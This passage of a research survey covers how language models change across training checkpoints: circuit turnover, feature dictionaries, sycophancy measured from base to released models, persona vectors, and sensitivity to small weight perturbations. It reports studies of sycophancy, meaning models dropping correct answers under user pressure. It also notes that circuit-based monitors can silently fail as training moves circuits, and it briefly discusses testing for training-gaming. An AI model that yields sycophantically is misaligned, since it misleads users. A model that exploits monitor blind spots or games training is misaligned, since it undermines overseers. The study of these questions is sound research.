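The larger model's agreement accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, or from 2 failures to 10 on 192 sentence pairs. If no pair failed at both checkpoints, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models also fell, from 96.9% to 91.7%, so the decline is probably real. The larger model's average gap rose slightly over the same period, from 3.21 to 3.48 nats, so its gaps must have spread out, with more of them below zero.

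The larger model's final errors were all on sentences in which the other noun differs in number from the subject, such as "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may be using the number of the nearer noun instead of the subject's. The timing is consistent with the switch to the new route causing these errors, but they did not test this.

#### Ten seeds and two loss spikes

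In all ten smaller runs, at least one of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end. The most important head changed in six runs, sometimes to one in an earlier layer and sometimes to one in a later layer. In the eight normal runs, the neuron count fell from 345–766 to 6–58.

The other two runs had loss spikes, and Kishino and colleagues left them out of their measurements. In one, the model kept making verbs agree through the spike, but none of its final 30 neurons had been among the 12 at step 50,000. In the other, the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it, and finished with 255 neurons, only one of them from its earlier set of 35. A disruption can therefore replace nearly all the neurons in a circuit whether or not the behavior suffers. In the normal runs, most of the neurons that mattered late in training had also mattered earlier.

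Most of the movement came before step 18,000, in the first 13% of the run. That step falls after the steep early drop in loss but well before the last stretch of training, when neighboring Pythia checkpoints are most alike. Later changes were mainly consolidation, with the layer 13 head's score rising from 55% to 67% between step 50,000 and the end.

### When induction heads form, and which ones last

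Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for the same kind of turnover in three models with about 1 billion active weights each: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of its 64 expert sub-networks. Xu ran up to ten checkpoints of each model on random sequences that contained a pair of tokens, A then B, once and ended with a second A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

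Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of any text.

| Model | Length of run (tokens) | Three or more induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks | Overlap of first and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 300 billion | by 6 billion | 300 billion | 33% |
| OLMo | 3.0 trillion | by 23 billion | 264 billion | 33% |
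| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | by 20 billion | 419 billion | 29% |

Induction heads formed within the first 2% or so of each run, and sinks spread much later. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire run, so the change could have been gradual.

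The last column takes all the heads that passed the test either when any head first did or at the end, and gives the share that passed both times. The final sets have only three or four heads, so one head more or less changes this share a lot. In OLMo, the share is low only because other heads joined later, but in the other two models, strong heads dropped out. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads gave B 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but only 3 times and 1 time by the end.

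Ablation showed that a head can fail the attention test, and so appear to have left the circuit, while still contributing to accuracy. Removing the three Pythia heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end, when they had become attention sinks. One of the two OLMoE heads failed the test because it had switched to attending to the previous copy of the current token, which is an earlier step in the same computation. Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

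Pythia's induction ability seems to have weakened on Xu's random-token test, although Xu describes the ability as stable. Pythia must have scored at least 10.2% when removing those heads lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, but Xu puts its final accuracy at only 4% to 5%. Random sequences are unlike the training text, so performance on ordinary repeated text may well have stayed stable. The low final accuracy also makes the late ablations noisy, which is why Xu compared them with removing random heads from the same layers. Each model had only one run.

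Factual recall also shows signs of turnover. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 40 checkpoints, up to step 200,000, and the final model to trace which heads contributed when the 7-billion-weight OLMo completed sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of". The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the heads that served only particular answers at step 200,000 or in the final model, just 20% did so in both.

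The final model came some 450,000 steps and 1.9 trillion tokens later, so this need not have been a last-minute reshuffle. The definition of the answer-specific group also inflates the turnover, because a head belongs to it only if it fails to qualify for the broader groups, and every group has a fixed threshold. A head that becomes slightly more active on other words can therefore leave the group while doing the same job as before. Feed-forward layers looked steadier, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit, which could hide changes among its thousands of neurons.

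### Features that depend on which checkpoints go in

Heads and neurons are convenient to track because they have the same label at every checkpoint. Many researchers prefer features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that stand for something recognizable, such as plural nouns. A feature dictionary is a learned list of these directions, and combining a few of them approximates any given vector. If researchers fit a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, the dictionaries order their features differently and contain partly different ones, so it is hard to follow one feature through training. Fitting a single dictionary to all the checkpoints together solves this.

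In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced how the unembedding matrix, or readout, reorganizes during training. This matrix has one row of weights per token and turns a model's last internal vector into a score for each token. They fitted a dictionary to all the rows at 32 checkpoints, giving each feature a fixed identity but a separate direction and strength at each checkpoint, so they could plot when each feature grew and faded. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600.

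In the 1-billion-weight Pythia, 24.1% of the features in one dictionary were strong near the start of training and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted another dictionary to the same model, using 32 checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%. Removing the part of the first dictionary's curves before step 256 still left 25.4%, so the difference came from the fitting and not from the range of steps examined. The 24.1% therefore can't be read as the share of the model's early structure that faded.

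The choice of checkpoints used to fit the dictionary can therefore affect whether a feature seems to vanish, and it can make two model families look different when they are not. OLMo 2 has few early-decaying features, but its earliest usable checkpoint for this analysis was step 150, so He and colleagues can't tell whether its readout really develops differently. Anyone who reports features that appear or disappear late in training should refit the dictionary on another range of checkpoints, then ablate the features to see whether they matter.

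The same study found that a model can encode information before using it to choose verbs, which makes it harder to date when an ability appears. At step 1,000, the 1-billion-weight Pythia gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues passed the internal vector from that step through the final model's readout, "are" became more probable. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, by step 512, a simple classifier could identify from the internal vector whether the subject was singular or plural nearly every time, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

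The swapped readout is weaker evidence than the classifier. It raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% after the researchers rotated the final readout to line up with the early one. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. He and colleagues therefore trained small models of 31 million weights that differed in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the model's answers caught up with its internal vectors sooner, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. So early in training, when a model starts answering correctly depends partly on how fast its readout learns. The lag between internal vectors and answers shrinks soon afterward, so it matters less for late checkpoints.

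How well a dictionary rebuilds a model's activations is also a poor guide to what the model uses. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components at eight checkpoints each. They then searched for the components needed either to rebuild the activations or to preserve the model's predictions. Rebuilding the activations required 73% of the components, while preserving the predictions required 6.6%.

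Activations rebuilt from only that 6.6% were almost as far from the originals as the average activation is, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 points in the median model. Most of the variation in these models' activations therefore had little effect on the predictions tested. A large change in activations between two checkpoints may fall entirely within that variation.

### What a moved circuit implies

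In the circuit studies, the mechanism changed while behavior stayed nearly constant. This can happen because many different arrangements of attention heads produce the same behavior, just as weights can change a lot without changing what the network computes.

Steady answers on a set of prompts are therefore weak evidence that the circuit has stayed the same. A change in the circuit, in turn, does not by itself establish a qualitative change in the sense used here, which requires the model to do something different on some class of inputs. A behavior can also flip while its circuit stays intact, if a small shift in the strength of the same components moves the margin across zero.

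Sometimes circuit and behavior do change together. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a dip in which Pythia models score below chance on a task before recovering. In the 160-million-weight model, one head put 0.9% of its attention on the second mention of a word at the low point, step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000, as performance recovered. The paper selects this head because it mattered in the mature model, then traces it back through earlier checkpoints. This method can show when a surviving head became active, but it misses heads that did the same job earlier and then stopped, like those Xu found.

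A monitor that tracks a circuit can fail if the circuit moves, even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a developer monitored how the 1-billion-weight Pythia handles agreement by tracking head 7 in layer 15, the most important head at step 2,000. By the end of training that head scored 4% on the two tests, so the monitor would have been nearly useless, and accuracy would not have dropped enough to warn the developer. A monitor for a safety-relevant behavior could fail in the same way if the developer built it on one checkpoint and kept using it as training continued.

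A new circuit may also behave differently on inputs outside the test set. This may have happened on the sentences with a misleading second noun, since the larger Pythia model got worse on them while its circuit was changing. Swapping outputs between checkpoints from before and after the change, on those sentences only, would show whether the new circuit causes the errors.

The same tests could show what happened inside OLMo 3 when its accuracy on easy sums collapsed and recovered. Wen and colleagues recorded the model's answers but did not trace its components. If the same heads and neurons did the arithmetic at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens, the collapse was a shift in the balance between two intact mechanisms. If different ones did, "mode-hopping" would describe the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Hakimi and colleagues found that such interventions took too much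 compute to run on 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model, but this comparison would need only three checkpoints.

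## Tracking sycophancy and persona traits through training

In 2026 several groups traced sycophancy through training. A model is sycophantic when it yields to a user who states an opinion or objects to its answer without offering new evidence. Sycophancy is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave one way when the model could behave another. Dispositions are harder to test than abilities such as arithmetic and verb agreement, which researchers can test with questions that have right answers.

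### A test that base models can take

The usual test asks a chatbot a question, pushes back on the answer and counts how often the chatbot gives in. A base model often can't take this test because it has only learned to continue text. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, had to filter out replies in which base models made up further questions. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, had to leave the base OLMo 2 out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message. (They are a different group from the Yao and colleagues who traced the verb-agreement circuit.)

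Huang and Cai avoid much of this problem by writing the first part of the conversation themselves. In one of their 240 moral accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's verdict. The user then states an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), challenges the verdict without naming another ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. After that, the user asks for a second verdict, and the researchers measure the probabilities the model gives to "wrong" and "acceptable". They test every account with each verdict as the assistant's first, and they label the speakers "User" and "Assistant", a format that base models can follow.

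From these probabilities they compute two measures, averaged over the accounts and both planted verdicts:

capitulation = P(flip after an opposing opinion) − P(flip after the neutral remark)

deference = ½ × [P("wrong") if the user says "wrong" − P("wrong") if the user says "acceptable"]

The base OLMo 3 7B model has a capitulation of 0.54 and a deference of 0.42 out of a possible 0.5. A deference of 0.42 means that reversing the user's opinion moves the probability of "wrong" by 84 percentage points.

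At the end of the main pretraining stage, the same model abandoned the planted verdict with a probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark. A test without the neutral remark as a control would have counted those flips as sycophancy.

### How much the models yield

Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each following one model from early training to release.

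In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of main pretraining to 0.59 at step 2,000 of mid-training, when the training data first included instructions. Those 2,000 steps cover about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the number the model had already been trained on.

Roughly two fifths of this rise in capitulation came from the model getting better at holding a conversation, as it kept its verdict more often when nobody was pressing it. The average probability of a flip after the neutral remark fell from 0.46 to about 0.32, while the probability after an opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91. Deference also doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43. But when the researchers put the user's opinion in the first message, with no earlier verdict to defend, deference stayed at about 0.33. The model already followed opinions before mid-training, but the way it handled them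 in conversations with several turns changed.

Capitulation changed differently in other model lineages. In Apertus, at 8 billion weights, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no lasting trend, and supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon, an open model family from the IFM team, already capitulated at its first measured checkpoint. The version with 3.7 billion weights showed no sustained trend over 53 pretraining and mid-training checkpoints.

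Post-training raised average capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median change in capitulation from base to released model was 0.11. Two versions of OLMo 3 share a base, but on the moral accounts capitulation fell in the Instruct model and rose in the Think model, which reasons before it answers. On a second set of items, which were factual claims, it rose in both. Whether post-training makes a model more sycophantic can therefore depend on the subject of the questions.

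### Which questions they yield on

Two checkpoints that yield by the same amount on average can yield on different questions. Huang and Cai record how much a model yields on each item and call this its item map. For each account, they compute how far pressure moves the log-odds of a flip. They use log-odds because an item that already flips 95% of the time has little room to rise in probability and would look insensitive to pressure.

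Item maps can agree for an uninteresting reason, which is that some accounts are hard to judge and flip without pressure at every checkpoint. In the median released model, answers given without pressure explain 71% of the variation between moral accounts in the effect of pressure. Huang and Cai remove this influence. They predict the released model's map from an earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers, then add that checkpoint's own map and see how much the prediction improves:

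I = 1 − error(unpressured answers + map) / error(unpressured answers)

The errors are measured on accounts that were not used for fitting. A score of 0 means the earlier map adds nothing, and the released model itself scores 1. The table gives scores for the effect of stated opinions on the moral accounts. Tülu 3 is a set of assistants that the Allen Institute built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. A sibling is another released assistant with the same base.

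| Released model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The high scores after preference optimization are expected, since only a reinforcement-learning stage separates those checkpoints from the released models. The low scores for the base models are more informative, because OLMo 3's base model already yields often, but the questions it yields on are a poor guide to the ones the finished assistants will yield on. For Instruct, the score doubles during preference optimization, which Shiromani found moved the weights by only 0.09% of their norm.

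Models trained from the same base can behave very differently on the same question. In the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability of Hermes 3, an assistant built on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant from the same base, it rose from 0.49 to 0.60. These differences matter to auditors with limited time. For the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, using the preference-stage checkpoint to find the fifth of items most sensitive to pressure gave a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a sibling and 0.20 for random choice.

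Item maps also change during pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 sequences, the median score between neighboring measured checkpoints was 0.01 to 0.13. K2-Horizon's maps were more stable during mid-training, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 for its two sizes, but they still predicted little of the released model's map.

Some of this instability may come from the test. Huang and Cai ask each question with the two answers in both orders, and a reliable map should look the same either way. Agreement between the orders is 0.71 for OLMo 3 Instruct but only 0.09 for the released Apertus 8B, whose sensitivity to order began during pretraining. Apertus's neighboring checkpoints are also hundreds of billions of tokens apart, so low scores between them are weak evidence of sudden change.

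### Trait directions that form early

Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that stand for character traits, give a more stable picture. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3.

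Base models don't reliably obey an instruction to be sycophantic, so the researchers described a character instead. One description says that Alex has a compulsion to please everyone, and another says that he prides himself on intellectual honesty. The model then continues a sentence about what Alex would do if, for example, a friend asked whether his business idea was brilliant. A second model acts as judge and keeps only coherent continuations that fit the description. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

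v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite trait)

Researchers test a trait's vector by steering, which means adding a scaled copy of the vector to the model's activations while it writes. A judge then scores how much more of the trait appears.

Usable vectors first appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Traits appeared at different times, and humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished Instruct model, although later vectors generally worked better. The vectors kept changing direction, mostly early on. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would score near 0.

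Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these traits and post-training mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Their evidence that each trait keeps a single direction throughout training is weaker. When they derived the evil vector from dialogues or short stories instead of descriptions, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all of them steered the model. Since quite different directions can produce the same trait, an early vector that still works doesn't show that the model preserved that direction. Steering with the evil vector also raised the judge's average score only from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100 in the finished base model. In Apertus, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the released assistant.

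These results are compatible with the changing item maps because a general tendency can persist while the questions that trigger it change. Steering tests whether shifting a model's activations can make it express a trait, whereas an item map records which questions bring the behavior out. Huang and Cai found that adding a direction to the activations could change how much a model yielded without moving its item map toward the Think model's.

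### Disagreement about the stage

Researchers disagree about which training stage produces sycophancy, partly because they test different behaviors. Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They separately measured two quantities that are combined when researchers only count changed answers. The margin is how strongly the model initially prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion shrinks that margin. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the margin.

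Suppose "I think the answer is B" shifts both a base model and the assistant trained from it 1.5 nats toward B. The base model can switch to B if it preferred its own answer by 1 nat, but the assistant will not if it preferred that answer by 4 nats. The assistant then looks less sycophantic, although the user's opinion moved it just as much.

Post-training multiplied the margins by about two to twenty. The base models already responded more to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger known to be unreliable. Base and released models agreed on which of two suggestions had the larger effect in 196 of 200 comparisons. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

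The results were different for giving up an answer in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, while released models abandoned more than half of their least certain ones. The base models' behavior seems to conflict with the high capitulation of OLMo 3's base model, but Yao and colleagues let each model choose its first answer. A model may give up a planted verdict, as in the OLMo 3 test, more easily because it never favored that verdict. Another possible reason is that OLMo 3's base model had already seen instructions in mid-training.

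Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found a large change after pretraining. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could answer, the cues changed 5.3% of the base model's answers and 57.7% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning.

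Researchers disagree most about the preference optimization stage. Many blame it for sycophancy because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and found that preference optimization raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every tested model answered correctly at first, then challenged the answers in 11 ways.

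| Test of OLMo 3 7B | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
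| Flatters or avoids challenging the user (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The base model's 78.4% is hard to interpret because the rebuttal test has no neutral remark to subtract, and a base model may drop an answer because it isn't committed to any. The scores after supervised fine-tuning are more comparable, and how much preference optimization changes them depends on the test. Steering toward sycophancy with persona vectors became less effective after preference optimization, even though Blank and colleagues found the model giving in more often at that stage.

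### Drift or a response to new data

Average yielding seems to change mostly in response to new data. It jumped at a boundary between training stages in both OLMo 3 and Apertus, and it showed no lasting trend during Apertus's long pretraining. But Huang and Cai note that Apertus's pretraining data already contained some instruction-style text, so such text alone doesn't explain the change.

The best causal evidence comes from Blank and colleagues, who kept the prompts and training method fixed and changed only the answers. Half of OLMo 3's main preference data pairs a preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model with a rejected one from a small Qwen3 model. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on their test. A model trained only on these pairs dropped 35% of its correct answers, up from 12% before this training. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers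 were preferred, the trained model dropped 0.6%.

The answers looked harmless. Only 4% of the full preference dataset consists of multi-turn conversations, and a search found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers written by different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two answer-writing models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A developer looking for flattery in the data would therefore have missed the cause.

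This also complicates the conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is mainly responsible. Yang and colleagues scored the training data by how strongly it activated a sycophancy direction. Fine-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples, and there were far more of them, 17 times as many for OLMo 3. But much of the fine-tuning data was written by other assistants that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule out this indirect influence of preference training.

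Item maps change both within and between training stages. Late in OLMo 3's mid-training, with the data mix unchanged, the map at step 40,000 predicted the map at step 45,000 with a score of 0.68, and the step 45,000 map predicted the end-of-stage map with 0.90. The end-of-stage map predicted the map at the first measured checkpoint of the next stage, which trains on longer documents, with a score of only 0.09. Here the change of stage altered the map far more than continued training did. Earlier in pretraining, though, maps from neighboring checkpoints had little in common even when the data mix stayed the same, so drift within a stage can also reorder the questions on which a model yields.

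There is less evidence that drift changes how strong a disposition is. In the most striking case so far, Wen and colleagues gave the two OLMo 3 checkpoints from the main pretraining stage identical further training, and the resulting models differed greatly in how well they resisted attack. Sycophancy could be tested similarly by giving several neighboring pretraining checkpoints the same fine-tuning and comparing how much the resulting assistants give in to users.

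None of these sycophancy and persona studies tests for deception or for training-gaming, which means behaving well in training to avoid being changed by it. A model can give sycophantic answers whether or not it is hiding anything. The evil persona vector comes from text about a malicious character, so finding it in a base model shows that the model can write such a character, not that it has malicious aims. To look for training-gaming, researchers would have to give each checkpoint pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest that the model is still in training, then compare its responses.

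## Perturbing a checkpoint to test what small displacements do

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a model's behavior changed, but not that the small movement of the weights between them caused the change. By the later checkpoint, the model has also trained on new text, the learning rate may have fallen, and the optimizer's running averages have changed. The run happened only once, so nobody knows how the model would have behaved if its weights had ended up slightly different.

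To test what a small displacement does, researchers copy a checkpoint, change one copy's weights slightly, and continue training both copies on the same batches in the same order. The copies differ only in that change, so it must cause any later difference between them.

### One nudge at two checkpoints

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* describes 364 such pairs, most of them copies of a model with 76.8 million weights that trained for 5,000 steps on web text. The researchers nudged one component at a time. It was either the weights or one of the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The average of past gradients sets the direction of the next update, and the average of past squared gradients scales the update to each weight. For a component z and a random direction r, the nudge is

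z(nudged) = z + ε × ‖z‖ × r / ‖r‖

With ε at 0.00001, the perturbation moves the weights by 1/100,000 of their norm. Training moves the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model about 1,200 times as far in the last 1,000 steps.

The researchers nudged the weights at step 2,000 and trained the nudged and original copies for 200 more steps. The copies then disagreed about the most probable next token at 35.7% of positions. They gave different answers to 16.2% of the questions on three benchmarks of common sense and school science, and only one of their 128 generated texts matched. Yet their loss on held-out text was almost the same. On 200 questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of practical common sense, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. The same nudge at step 4,000 changed none of the 200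 answers.

The researchers also trained a released OLMo 2 model with about 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 more steps and slightly perturbed copies of it at several points during that training. The table compares the copies 1,000 steps after the perturbation.

| Difference between the copies | Small model, from step 2,000 | Small model, from step 4,000 | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that differ | about 27% | 1% to 1.5% | 2.3% |
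| Generated texts still identical | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Benchmark answers that differ | 13% | 1% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| KL divergence (nats per token) | about 0.20 | 0.0004 to 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

The OLMo figures were much the same after 200 steps, with 2.27% of top predictions different and 65.7% of generated texts identical. The researchers conclude that the small model's pattern carries over to a larger one. But 2.27% is about a sixteenth of the 35.7% in the small model at step 2,000, and OLMo behaves much more like the small model at its stable checkpoint.

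### How a tiny difference grows

A small difference in the weights slightly changes the gradient, which changes Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. These averages change the next update, which adds to the difference in the weights, and the loop repeats at every step. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of its average squared gradient, so where that average is very small, a slight difference can change the update a lot. Nudging either running average had about as much effect as nudging the weights, so two checkpoints with identical weights can still develop differently if their running averages differ.

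Making the nudge to the weights a hundred times larger left the copies about as far apart after 200 steps. This suggests that training amplifies almost any difference, perhaps even a rounding error, until the copies reach a typical distance from each other.

At the sensitive checkpoint, the two copies' updates after 200 steps differed by 0.96 times the length of an update. This implies a cosine similarity of about 0.54, so the copies were still moving partly in the same direction, although the researchers call such updates nearly independent. Two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by √2, or about 1.41, times their length. The difference was 1.43 when the researchers changed the order of the batches instead of nudging the model.

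The learning rate explains most of the contrast between checkpoints. Across ten checkpoints of the small model, its correlation with the eventual difference between updates was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the researchers' sensitivity score. The rate rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so it was about 3.7 times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. In runs with two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the stable ones at step 5,000, when the learning rate was at its lowest. Adding the researchers' score to simple measures such as the learning rate did not consistently improve predictions for a seed left out of the fitting.

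They also suppressed the effect by damping the optimizer during sensitive stretches. After the same nudge at step 2,000, only 0.83% of top predictions differed and 88.3% of generated texts stayed identical. Timing the damping by gradient size gave a similar result for top predictions, with 0.76% differing, but kept fewer texts identical. Both methods made the results more reproducible but raised the final loss substantially, by about 0.11 nats.

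Other experiments also suggest that training is least stable early on. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge during an initial chaotic phase, and that the effect fades quickly as training continues. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) tested a change to the data instead of the weights. For each of eight seeds, the experimenters inserted a single row of text into a training run and compared that run with a twin that had the same seed. The gap between the twins' losses was about a hundred times larger at step 300 than at step 210. Different kinds of inserted text produced nearly identical gaps throughout the run, so the divergence seems to come from the disturbance itself, not from what the text taught the model.

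The sensitive checkpoint comes extremely early by the standards of a large model. By step 2,000, the small model had trained on about 262 million tokens, which Pythia processes in 125 steps. The OLMo model had finished pretraining, so it provides better evidence about late training. But its extra training was a resumed run with a low learning rate and small batches, not part of the original run.

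### What the changed answers mean

A tiny nudge left the copies from the sensitive checkpoint 39% to 40% of the weight norm apart after 1,000 steps. OLMo 3 moved less than half as far in roughly the last 100,000 steps of its main pretraining. The copies from the stable checkpoint ended less than 1.5% apart, and their predictions hardly differed. So the most dramatic result shows that a small initial difference can lead to a very different model, not that two models with nearly the same weights behave very differently.

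A variant of the OLMo experiment that used a different optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights is a better test of that. After a nudge to the weights or to Muon's running average and 200 more steps, the copies were only 0.002% to 0.024% of the weight norm apart, and 1.1% to 1.6% of their top predictions differed. The share of differing predictions stayed about the same even though the copies ended about six times closer together at step 2,000 than at step 250. Near ties between the two leading tokens probably explain this, since a top prediction can't change unless some token's score moves by at least half the gap between them.

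Generated text makes these flips more visible, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If a model has a 1.3% chance of choosing a different token at each position, the chance that a 64-token text stays identical is 0.987^64, or about 43%. In the Muon experiment at step 2,000, about 1.3% of top predictions differed and 39.6% of generated texts were identical. A few near ties are therefore enough to change most of the texts a model writes, even if its abilities haven't changed.

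A changed disposition would make the flips lean in one direction on some class of inputs, for example toward yielding to the user. In the experiments on the small model, many answers changed while accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the flips had no clear direction on those benchmarks. But the benchmarks don't test dispositions, so they could have missed a shift in sycophancy. Running Huang and Cai's tests on both copies would be a direct way to check for one.

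### Later checkpoints that fine-tune worse

In the nudging experiments, models became more stable as the learning rate fell. But a late checkpoint can be stable under continued training and still be easily damaged by a given change to its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, the 1-billion-weight OLMo model kept improving as a base model throughout pretraining, but it did worse after instruction tuning at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion, which the paper calls catastrophic overtraining. Its score after tuning fell by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and several other scores dropped to the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. The paper reports no such effect in the 7-billion-weight OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens.

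"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the decline to progressive sensitivity, in which the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has trained. The paper tests this by training small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then adding random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The damage to the models' predictions on web text grew steadily with the length of training. At first, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so the noisy model still benefited from longer training. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster and the noisy model got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped loss curve.

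They also prove that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose the noise has variance γ² and the network has d dimensions. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the noisy loss by as much as 0.2. A feature of strength 0.05 raises it by at least 0.0025, because the noise in that feature adds more error than the feature removes. The theorem shows that overtraining can happen, but real language models are not linear, so it may not explain what happened in OLMo.

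Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate limits the damage, but the model often learns the new task less well. Whether overtraining appears in practice therefore depends on how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so a later checkpoint had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling rate is the main cause.

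The learning rate limits how steep a valley in the loss a model can stay in. In the one-weight example of Hu and colleagues, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηd, where η is the learning rate and d is the steepness of the valley. If ηd is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weight farther from it than before. The model can therefore settle only where d is below 2/η. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value, the model can settle in valleys up to ten times as steep, where the same displacement raises the loss more. Neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent tend to approach this limit, but it's less certain that language models do, since they train with random batches and adaptive optimizers.

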